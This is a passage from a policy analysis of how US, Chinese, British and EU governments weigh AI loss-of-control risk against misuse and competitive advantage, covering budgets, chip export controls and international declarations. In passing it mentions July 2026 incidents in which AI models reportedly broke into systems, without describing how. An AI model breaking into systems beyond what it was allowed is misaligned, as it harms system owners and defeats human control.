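Experts disagree about loss of control. At the forum in the Capitol, some people expected general-purpose AI within the decade and others in ten or twenty years. The report also notes a view that the idea is too incoherent or too distant to deserve attention now. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which closed before the July incidents, national security practitioners ranked misuse as the most important AI threat.

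If disagreement were the main obstacle, new evidence should have led to stronger measures. Instead, it slightly changed which topics policy covers. The September accord covers alignment and unintended access, which the June order does not, but it sets no compulsory rules on either. Still, the evidence was hardly decisive, because an official could accept every detail of the July incidents and doubt that a model will ever escape for good.

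### Company resistance and the fear of delay

The best-documented case of companies resisting a remedy concerns misuse. In May, Trump rejected a draft order that would have let developers give the government up to 90 days of early access to models with dangerous hacking abilities. The signed version allows up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the draft failed after industry complained of overregulation, although access was voluntary in both versions. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI," referring to the agency that approves medicines, but Lennett notes that both texts ruled out mandatory licensing.

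Companies worried that a longer review could delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests, according to The Washington Times (2026). Besides Sacks, the newspaper names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as reported opponents of the draft, and OpenAI as a reported supporter. Several leading developers have accepted commitments on loss of control in the EU's code and in the September accord. Companies seem to resist delay whichever danger it is meant to reduce. That helps explain why Washington asks so little of them on either danger, but not why it does less about loss of control than about misuse.

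Trump said he rejected the draft because the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead," the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* reports. He was talking about a voluntary test for hacking ability, so fear of losing the lead can weaken measures against misuse too.

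But this fear should hold back action on loss of control more than action on misuse, because governments can fight much misuse without slowing AI development. Some of the remedies even require more AI. The June order promotes AI tools that find software flaws and calls for rural hospitals and community banks to have access to them. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong agreement between American and Chinese documents that AI can improve safety. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in the ABC News report that the skills models need for cyberattacks also make them useful for defense. Someone who fears losing control of a model may instead want its developer to wait until people understand it better, and waiting shrinks a lead. Trump has accepted measures on control that don't delay development, such as the research he ordered for the national security agencies.

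Fear of losing a lead does not fully explain why governments hesitate to regulate loss of control. The EU, which has no lead, has regulated it, but the UK and China have kept to voluntary measures even though neither is ahead of the United States. Both want growth from AI, and delay would threaten that growth.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They accepted this limit on machines to prevent an accident that no enemy would have caused. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 96 percent of practitioners also wanted people to make that decision.

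The limit was easy to accept because it leaves both countries free to build any model they like, and no AI company depends on selling machines that launch missiles by themselves. Leaders also have a personal motive, since a president or party chief who hands the decision to launch to software gives up the greatest power of the office. Human control benefits a country even if its rival cheats, because it makes the country less likely to start a war over a false alarm. That danger was already familiar from 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

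The agreement is still little more than a stated intention, because neither government can easily check the other's launch systems and neither seems to have given up anything it wanted. AI can also influence the decision to launch without making it, for example by sorting the warnings a leader sees.

Governments have accepted weaker requirements for human control where machine speed brings a military advantage. American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person doesn't always have to approve each strike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about such weapons.

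### Disbelief or a low ranking

American, Chinese and European officials worry about biological weapons, which could kill millions of people, so they seem to think at least some catastrophes are worth acting to prevent. They probably find a terrorist with a pathogen more believable than an AI system escaping its developers' control. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable" risks fits this explanation, because nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control in advance.

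However, disbelief can't explain why Washington does so little about the dangers it does believe in. Trump took AI-assisted hacking seriously enough to sign an order about it, yet he cut the period of early access by two-thirds and kept early access voluntary. The order's section on advanced models does not cover biological weapons. Washington's narrow view of which catastrophes are real therefore explains much of why it acts more on misuse than on loss of control, but its unwillingness to lose time restricts what it does about both.

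The July incidents made it a little harder to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, but they did too little damage to show how Washington would respond to a grave case. A smaller test is whether officials prepare the plan that Egan and colleagues suggested, which would make testing and information-sharing compulsory if the voluntary arrangements failed. Preparing the plan wouldn't slow any developer down, so fear of losing the lead would be a poor reason not to do it.

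## Whether budgets match the stated priorities

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $46 billion for military AI computing and $27 million for CAISI, the federal center that tests advanced models, or about $1,700 for computing for every dollar for testing. This ratio is limited evidence of the government's priorities, even though budgets ought to be better evidence than speeches. Congress will probably never approve the $46 billion, and a government can also make developers careful by passing a law that costs it almost nothing.

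### Requests, plans and hoped-for money

In the United States, the president requests money for agencies, but Congress decides how much to appropriate. The American fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. British ministers plan spending several years ahead, though Parliament approves it annually. Governments also announce totals that include money investors haven't committed.

| | Money for | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
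|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Military AI computing | $46 billion | FY2027 | Request, unlikely to pass |
| US | Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing | $1.2 billion | FY2027 | Request, left out of the House bill |
| US | AI research through the National Science Foundation | $655 million | FY2027 | Request |
| US | CAISI | $10 million | FY2026 | Appropriation |
| US | CAISI | $27 million | FY2027 | Request |
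| UK | AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2 billion | 2026–2030 | Planned allocation |
| UK | AI Security Institute (part of the £2 billion) | £240 million | 2026–2030 | Planned allocation |
| UK | AI research through the main public research funder | £1.6 billion | 2026–2030 | Planned allocation |
| EU | InvestAI | €200 billion | Announced 2025 | Announcement, €150 billion of it private |
| EU | Outside experts on the risks of general-purpose AI | About €9 million | 2025 | Tender |
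| China | National AI investment fund | 60 billion yuan | Set up 2025 | Capital to invest over years |
| China | Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan | Set up 2024 | Capital to invest over years |
| China | AI safety | No national figure | | |

The 46 billion dollars would pay to replace the Pentagon's scattered clusters of AI chips with large government-owned computing centers, some contractor-run centers and portable units for the field, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, describes the project as a multiyear effort, so comparing the full sum with a single year of other spending exaggerates its size.

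All of it belongs to a $350 billion package that Trump wanted Congress to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement. House Republicans offered only $60 billion for defense in July, and the Senate had not voted on any version by the midterms, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026). The Democrats' victory probably ended the bill's chances, according to *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen" (*Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, Newsroom America, 2026).

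CAISI's funding is much smaller but more certain. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to House appropriators, notes that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, 55 million dollars for AI work in 2026, including 10 million for CAISI. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for lawmakers, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), puts the 2027 request at 27 million, while NIST's budget officials put it at 28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, in *NIST Budget Update*).

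The UK's 2 billion pounds covers the planned expansion of public computing capacity, up to 500 million for a "Sovereign AI Unit," and the testing institute, which gets 12 percent of the total (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*). AI is the research funder's biggest single investment area, at 1.6 billion pounds. That figure includes some work for the science ministry, so it may partly overlap with the 2 billion (UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*).

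Three-quarters of the 200 billion euros that von der Leyen announced for InvestAI in February 2025 was money that private investors said they hoped to put into European AI over five years. The first public money was to come from existing EU programs. The clearest figure for safety spending is the value of a tender for outside experts to help the Commission's AI Office assess dangers such as loss of control, which excludes the salaries of the officials who enforce the AI Act.

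Chinese figures are even harder to compare. A state investment fund buys stakes in companies over many years and aims to recover its money, so its capital can't be counted as annual spending or as a grant. State banks provided part of the chip fund's capital, and many of the chips it supports have nothing to do with AI. Local governments add subsidies that outsiders can't reliably total.

### An American ratio

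The 2027 US budget request gives one possible ratio of AI capability spending to safety spending. Capability spending would include $46 billion for military computing, $2.4 billion for a mostly classified item called "AI-enabled deterrence," $0.5 billion for military AI projects, $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and $0.66 billion for AI research at the National Science Foundation, for a total of about $50.8 billion. If safety spending includes only CAISI's $27 million, the ratio is about 1,880 to 1.

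| What the analyst counts | Capability | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lines above | $50.8 billion | $27 million | 1,880 to 1 |
| Add military drones | $104.4 billion | $27 million | 3,865 to 1 |
| Count all of NIST's AI work as safety | $50.8 billion | $73 million | 695 to 1 |
| Drop the military lines that depend on reconciliation | $1.9 billion | $27 million | 69 to 1 |
| Drop those lines and count all of NIST's AI work | $1.9 billion | $73 million | 25 to 1 |

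An honest report could give either 25 or nearly 3,900 for the same government in the same year. It is doubtful whether drone spending should count as AI spending, because much of the money buys aircraft, boats and defenses against enemy drones. The Pentagon has grouped drones with AI before. In its 2026 request, aerial drones accounted for 9.4 billion of the 13.4 billion dollars for "AI and autonomy", according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

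Research spending is also hard to interpret, because some of it pays for work on making AI safer, and official statistics don't separate this work out. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, sorts projects by whether AI is their main subject, so it counts studies of how to control a model together with studies of how to make it more capable. By that definition, the National Science Foundation planned 494 million dollars of core AI research for 2025 and the Pentagon's DARPA planned 314 million (Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*).

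Even CAISI's budget is only partly for safety. The administration justified the increase by saying it would speed up innovation and strengthen America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors." Five million dollars of the increase would go to research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values." A presentation by NIST (2026) lists secure deployment among the center's focus areas, along with spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China. If only half of CAISI's work makes AI less dangerous, the first ratio doubles. But officials who care about safety may be describing safety work in these terms to get it past the White House.

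### Why spending shares are weak evidence

Testing costs much less than computing centers. CAISI's requested increase of about $16 million comes with 34 new posts in NIST's AI work, or roughly $470,000 per post. If CAISI hired another 1,000 people at that cost, it would have one of the largest groups of AI testers in the world, and the first ratio would still be about 100 to 1. The government would also struggle to find that many qualified people.

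Regulation makes budgets a less reliable measure of priorities, because companies bear most of its cost. The EU would rank well below the UK on visible safety spending, but its AI Act places far heavier duties on developers than any British law does. Trump's decision to revoke Biden's reporting requirement barely changed the federal budget.

Most spending on AI is private. American technology companies put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centers, so the US government can push AI development forward without paying for any. A government could spend its entire AI budget on safety and still race to develop AI by approving power plants quickly and keeping rules light. The UK's 12 percent looks cautious partly because the British government can't afford a 46-billion-dollar computing program.

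Safety spending can also be part of other budgets. In 2024 a British research agency, ARIA, began a 59-million-pound program to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and that money doesn't appear in the testing institute's budget. This is probably normal in China, where members of the country's AI safety association likely fund any safety work from their general budgets, and companies pay for much of the content testing that regulators require. The lack of a national figure for China is therefore consistent with either indifference to catastrophe or a substantial effort spread across many institutions.

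### The comparison with nuclear power

The United States also funds both nuclear power and its safety. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* requests 1.55 billion dollars for nuclear energy in 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, has recently had a budget of a little under 1 billion dollars a year, so the ratio of energy to safety funding is roughly 1.6 to 1. Like the AI ratio, it can easily change depending on what is counted. Adding the 32.8 billion dollars requested for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons would raise it to about 35 to 1.

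The civil ratio is still far more balanced than any of the AI ratios, mostly because the law requires a license to run a commercial reactor. The commission therefore needs staff to examine applications and inspect plants, and it recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, so taxpayers pay little. CAISI doesn't issue licenses and has no companies to charge. If Congress required licenses for advanced AI, a large safety budget would probably follow within a few years, even if politicians were no more willing to spend public money on safety.

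The history of nuclear power may be more instructive than the ratio. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and Congress broke it up largely because critics thought promotion was getting in the way of safety. CAISI now has a similar dual role, looking for dangers in American models while helping American companies win customers.

### What grows and what survives when money is short

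Changes from one year's budget to the next are better evidence of officials' priorities. Testing is cheaper than computing in both years, so the price difference matters much less, and cuts show what officials are willing to give up.

CAISI's proposed budget matches the stated priorities. The White House wanted to cut NIST's budget from $1,847 million in 2026 to $854 million in 2027. Much of the 2026 budget was for one-off projects added by members of Congress, but even excluding those, the proposed cut was 28 percent. Funding would fall by $28 million for quantum technology and $19 million for biotechnology, while AI would gain $17 million and CAISI's budget would grow about two and a half times. Someone in the administration evidently wanted more AI testing, whether for safety, sales or both.

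The same request would cut 707 million dollars from CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, according to MeriTalk. The cut is 44 times what CAISI would gain, and CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The White House accused the agency of censorship, which may explain the cut better than indifference to hacking. The request also came two months before Trump's order on AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the next request keeps the cut, it will be harder to believe that the order reflected a high priority.

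In its science funding, the administration clearly favored AI. In July it pledged 5 billion dollars for AI in research, while its chief science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, would lose 5 billion dollars (Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). The National Science Foundation would lose more than half its budget, and it expected to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals instead of 18 percent. The planned AI spending is too small to account for all these cuts, so the administration probably had other reasons for most of them.

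Congress has not accepted all of this. The White House wanted to move $1.2 billion from the Energy Department's Office of Science to its AI and quantum office, but the House bill gave the AI office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. A year earlier, Congress gave each of the five research agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested. A foreign government that read only the president's budget would overestimate how much other science American politicians are willing to give up for AI.

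The war with Iran then created a real shortage. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the reconciliation money the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In November senators rescued nearly 69 billion dollars of the White House's reconciliation requests by moving them into the regular defense bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding among the areas that get extra money. The list, which the committee notes is incomplete, does not include AI computing centers.

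Military AI software also had no dedicated money in Trump's emergency request for 87.6 billion dollars in June, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), although Trump had told the armed forces that month to adopt AI faster. Lackey's company sells such software and would benefit from dedicated funding, but his account is consistent with the senators' list. In a shooting war, Washington replaced its missiles before it paid for AI. That counts somewhat against the idea that Washington puts a lead in AI above everything else, although the senators may have expected private companies to build the data centers.

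In Britain, by contrast, the science ministry, DSIT (2025), gave the AI Security Institute 66 million pounds for 2025/26 and planned 60 million for each of the next four years. If prices rise 2 percent a year, the institute's budget will be about 16 percent lower in real terms by the final year. DSIT's total research budget would grow faster than inflation over the same period. The ministry describes the institute's money as enough "to maintain current operations," so it spared the institute a deep cut but added nothing for testing much stronger models. These plans date from October 2025, and DSIT can move money between programs. An increase after the July 2026 break-ins by AI models would be good evidence that British ministers had become more worried.

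The US budget for 2027 was still unsettled in early December, and temporary funding was due to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize money for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), but an authorization only permits Congress to provide the money later. The House's draft budget gives NIST's laboratory programs slightly less than the White House requested, so lawmakers who want CAISI to grow will have to take money from other NIST research or find it elsewhere.

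## What chip trade shows about the price of an advantage

By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced AI chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number that the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that in November about 600,000 of Nvidia's chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Both governments were therefore giving up a benefit of the trade, which was export income for the US and computing power for China.

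Such costly choices are better evidence of priorities than most budgets. American policy has changed direction several times since 2022. The table lists what a government would probably have done at each step, depending on its top priority.

| American decision | If advantage over China came first | If revenue, trade peace or allies came first |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips (Oct. 2022) | Block sales, alone if necessary | Keep selling, or wait for allies to agree |
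| Worldwide "diffusion rule" (Jan. 2025) | Close routes through third countries | Let friendly countries buy freely |
| Withdrawal of that rule (May 2025) | Replace it quickly | Withdraw it and leave a gap |
| Halt and resumption of H20 sales (April–Aug. 2025) | Keep the halt, or sell only enough to hold back Chinese chipmakers | Resume sales in return for money or minerals |
| Permission to sell the H200 (Dec. 2025) | Refuse, or sell small numbers | Sell widely and take a share |
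| Limits on remote access (Nov. 2026) | Cut off computing that Chinese companies rent abroad | Let data centers keep their Chinese customers |

### Controls on military grounds

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export control office, began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China and planned to refuse most applications. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Its stated purpose was "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization." The uses it cited included faster military decisions, the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and mass surveillance. These are all things the Chinese state might do with AI, rather than dangers from AI itself.

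Export control law is about national security and foreign policy, so officials who mainly wanted a lead would also have written about weapons, and the wording is therefore not conclusive. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The bureau also acted before allies had agreed to similar controls, which is consistent with a government that ranked advantage above allies. It was, however, more lenient toward chip factories in China that American or allied companies owned.

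In January 2025 Biden's officials extended export licensing to much of the world and to the weights of the most advanced closed models. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they warned that AI could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. Both are risks of misuse rather than loss of control. Companies didn't have to comply with the rule until May 15, almost four months after Biden left office, so his officials would never have had to deal with the angry customers. That makes the rule weaker evidence that they were willing to sacrifice a lot of sales and goodwill.

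Trump's officials dropped the rule two days before that deadline. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. On the same day, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. A government that put advantage first could have done all this if it thought American chips would otherwise lose foreign markets to Huawei. But after promising a replacement, the bureau took eighteen months to issue new limits on sales to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. That delay fits a government that cared more about sales and foreign partners than about advantage.

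### Magnets, payments and a better chip

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the government restricted it too, amid concern that buyers could link H20s into supercomputers, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, as Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In July the government allowed sales of the unchanged chip to resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked this decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025).

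In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) described this as a sign that Trump would soften export controls for money. The payment doesn't make the chips less useful to an army. But the administration had signaled its approval a month before the payment became public, so access to rare-earth magnets probably explains the reversal better. American companies need those magnets for missiles and fighter jets as well as cars, so even officials who cared only about relative strength might have judged that losing them would hurt the United States more than the H20 would help China.

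On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20, to "approved customers" in China. He excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, Fortune (2025) reported. The government would collect 25 percent, which the White House described as an import tax because the chips would pass through the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan to China (DW).

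The tax is too small to explain the decision. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. If the tax applied to the full price, it raised about $600 million for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. The sales matter much more to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for them for months.

### Whether dependence is an advantage

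Officials who approve the sales deny they are giving up an advantage. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack," Tom's Hardware reported. By "stack" he meant the chips and the software that runs on them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and wanted to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Critics answer that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and that every chip sold to them shrinks the American lead. The H200 arrangement infuriated these critics, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

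A calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides could want the same thing. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, all from Chinese chips. If Washington sells China another 10, the American advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. Now suppose that in five years the United States will have 300 units. Chinese chipmakers would by then supply China with 60 units if they faced no American competition. If they did face it, they would supply only 30, and China would have another 15 from the United States. The American advantage would then be fivefold without the sales and almost sevenfold with them.

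Even if two officials both put advantage first, one who expects the contest to be decided within two years should therefore refuse the sale, while one who expects it to take a decade might approve it. An official who only wanted the money would also approve it.

The argument for selling American chips to China depends on how much they hold back Chinese chipmakers, which may not be much. When buyers can't get enough computing power, they can buy everything Huawei makes and still want Nvidia's chips, so imports add to China's total supply instead of replacing Chinese production. Lutnick also weakened his plan by describing it in public, though he may have been more interested in reassuring Americans who opposed the sales.

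In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with China, proposed terms for chip sales meant to preserve America's advantage. It accepted that Chinese dependence on American chips was useful, but it wanted to limit sales to chips only slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and to cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published the following January was looser (Federal Register, 2026).

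| Detail | If advantage came first | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | Slightly better than China's best | Allowed the H200, well ahead of Chinese chips; withheld Blackwell and Rubin |
| Volume | A low cap on China's total computing power | Capped sales at half of American shipments of the same chip; approved a quarter of the chips requested |
| Conditions | No buyers with military ties | Required independent tests and checks on users, but approved some buyers with alleged military ties |
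| Effect on American buyers | No delays | Required exporters to certify that there would be none |

The choice of approved buyers is the hardest part to reconcile with putting advantage first. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, almost a third of the total, and the Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. The original reason for the controls was to keep chips from that military, though the Pentagon's designation doesn't prove that the Chinese armed forces would use these chips.

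Officials also seem to have disagreed about how strict to be. Three people told The Information that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia says the reviews took more than half a year and came with strict conditions, which could also be true. The terms as a whole suggest that the US government is protecting its lead in the newest chips but will give up some of its lead in older ones for commercial gain and calmer relations with Beijing.

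### What Beijing gave up

China's leaders had to decide whether to accept the chips available to them. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese authorities told technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited the Financial Times. They did not impose an outright ban (Gizmodo). When Washington offered the H200, Beijing delayed again. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials were debating whether the purchases would deepen dependence on American technology. The chips also come from Taiwan, which makes relying on them more awkward for Beijing.

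Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July 2026 (Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August China let in the first H200s case by case. Each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American rules made it hard to send the chips to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong is outside the mainland but counts as China under American export rules, which may help explain why so many chips ended up there. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

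Beijing gave up computing power for self-reliance. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would fill six of the EU's planned gigafactories. A Chinese government that put growth or a lead in AI first would have bought as many chips as possible before Washington changed its mind, and one that wanted trade peace would have bought some to please Trump. Few other decisions by any of these governments show so clearly what they will give up.

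The refusal is good evidence that Beijing was not racing toward AGI on a short deadline, because a leadership that expected the race to be decided within two or three years would be unlikely to leave that much computing power in storage. Beijing could still be seeking a lead more slowly through self-reliance. The refusal also suggests that some Chinese officials take the American argument about dependence seriously.

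China's sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks, for two other reasons. Beijing may have been bargaining. Washington offered the better H200 after Beijing showed little enthusiasm for the H20, so Beijing might have hoped that refusing the H200 would bring an offer of Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in Southeast Asia or buying smuggled ones.

### Rented and smuggled chips

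In November 2026, Washington restricted the rental of computing power to Chinese companies. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. The bureau also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand but exempted many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A government that put revenue or foreign partners first would probably not have done this, although the exemption helps American cloud companies.

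The timing suggests a political motive. Huang had resigned the week before over allegations that included an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also leads the American side of the AI talks with China, had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually describes its rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

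This looks like the bargaining between agencies one would expect if Washington had no settled ranking. Yet the scandal pushed policy toward tighter controls, which suggests officials find sales to China hard to defend when the public is paying attention. On November 17 Nvidia announced, without explanation, that it was no longer shipping H200s to China. Three days later Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place." The government still allowed applications to sell the H200 and withheld the newest chips.

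Huang had returned as chief executive when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on December 3. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first such acknowledgment about China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

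Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said the door to China should be "slammed shut" and that losing the AI race was not an option. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to keep American chips from the Chinese military, but in the same statement she called for reining in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her position shows that someone can support export controls without wanting to race.

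Smuggling makes the controls weaker evidence of American priorities, because a government that announces a ban but doesn't pay for inspectors gives up less than it seems to. It also shows that some Chinese buyers are more eager for the chips than their government is. If Washington now closes both the rental and smuggling routes, Beijing will give up much more by refusing legal imports. If it then released the chips in Hong Kong, that would suggest it put self-reliance first only while doing so meant giving up little.

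## What governments have offered, refused and signed

American chip controls have cost Nvidia sales and left Chinese developers short of computing power. Governments have given up much less in their promises to one another about AI safety. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Three years later, neither the United States nor China had publicly promised the other to hold back a model.

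One way to judge whether a government would choose mutual restraint over a lead is to ask how much capability each promise would require it to give up. A government gives up capability if it agrees not to train a model, not to let a computer control a weapon, or to use less computing power. Even a government that wants a lead above everything else can agree to meet, study a danger or warn a rival about an accident, because doing so doesn't reduce its capability.

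A government's signature on such an agreement is weak evidence that it would accept a verified joint limit on AI, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government would accept the limit. Suppose also that willing governments sign a harmless declaration 95 percent of the time, and unwilling ones 85 percent of the time because it makes them look responsible. A signature should then raise the observer's estimate to only about 32 percent. If the text required a real sacrifice, which 60 percent of willing governments and 5 percent of unwilling ones would accept, a signature would raise the estimate to about 84 percent.

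If a government refused to sign the harmless declaration, the estimate would fall to 12.5 percent, a much bigger change than signing would cause. But that holds only if the observer is right about why governments refuse.

### Declarations and one round of talks, 2023 and 2024

China signed a warning about loss of control almost three years before Xi's Shanghai keynote, when it and the other Bletchley signatories listed "unintended issues of control" among the dangers of AI. The signatories promised to identify risks together, keep meeting, and make domestic policies that suited their own circumstances, but none of these promises limited the size of the models they could train.

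At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out at what point a model's abilities would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Any limit on AI needs such a threshold. China attended but did not sign. The following summit, in Paris, turned to other subjects before governments had agreed on any thresholds.

Even a legally binding promise may not require a government to give up any AI capability. In September 2024 the United States, the UK and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But the treaty exempts national security, so it would barely affect a race between states.

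The United States and China also talked directly. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) traces these talks to San Francisco in November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed to start them. The two teams met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and issued no joint text. The Americans said afterward they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. A planned second round never took place.

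Biden and Xi reached their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November, and each government published its own account of it. The agreement is the closest the two countries came to AI arms control under Biden, because it rules out a system that a military could build, although probably neither military wanted one.

### Refusals in Paris and at the United Nations

About 60 signatories, including China, France and the EU, backed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. It called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI and set no limit on what models could do. The United States and the UK refused to sign. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security, so its refusal doesn't suggest that it wanted less caution. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive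 regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. His speech is evidence against American support for restraint, although he was attacking regulation in general and Europe's in particular. A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, the United States signed a declaration on voluntary cooperation.

The United States and China have been wary of making promises about their armed forces. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a meeting on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed nonbinding principles that included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, but the United States and China did not.

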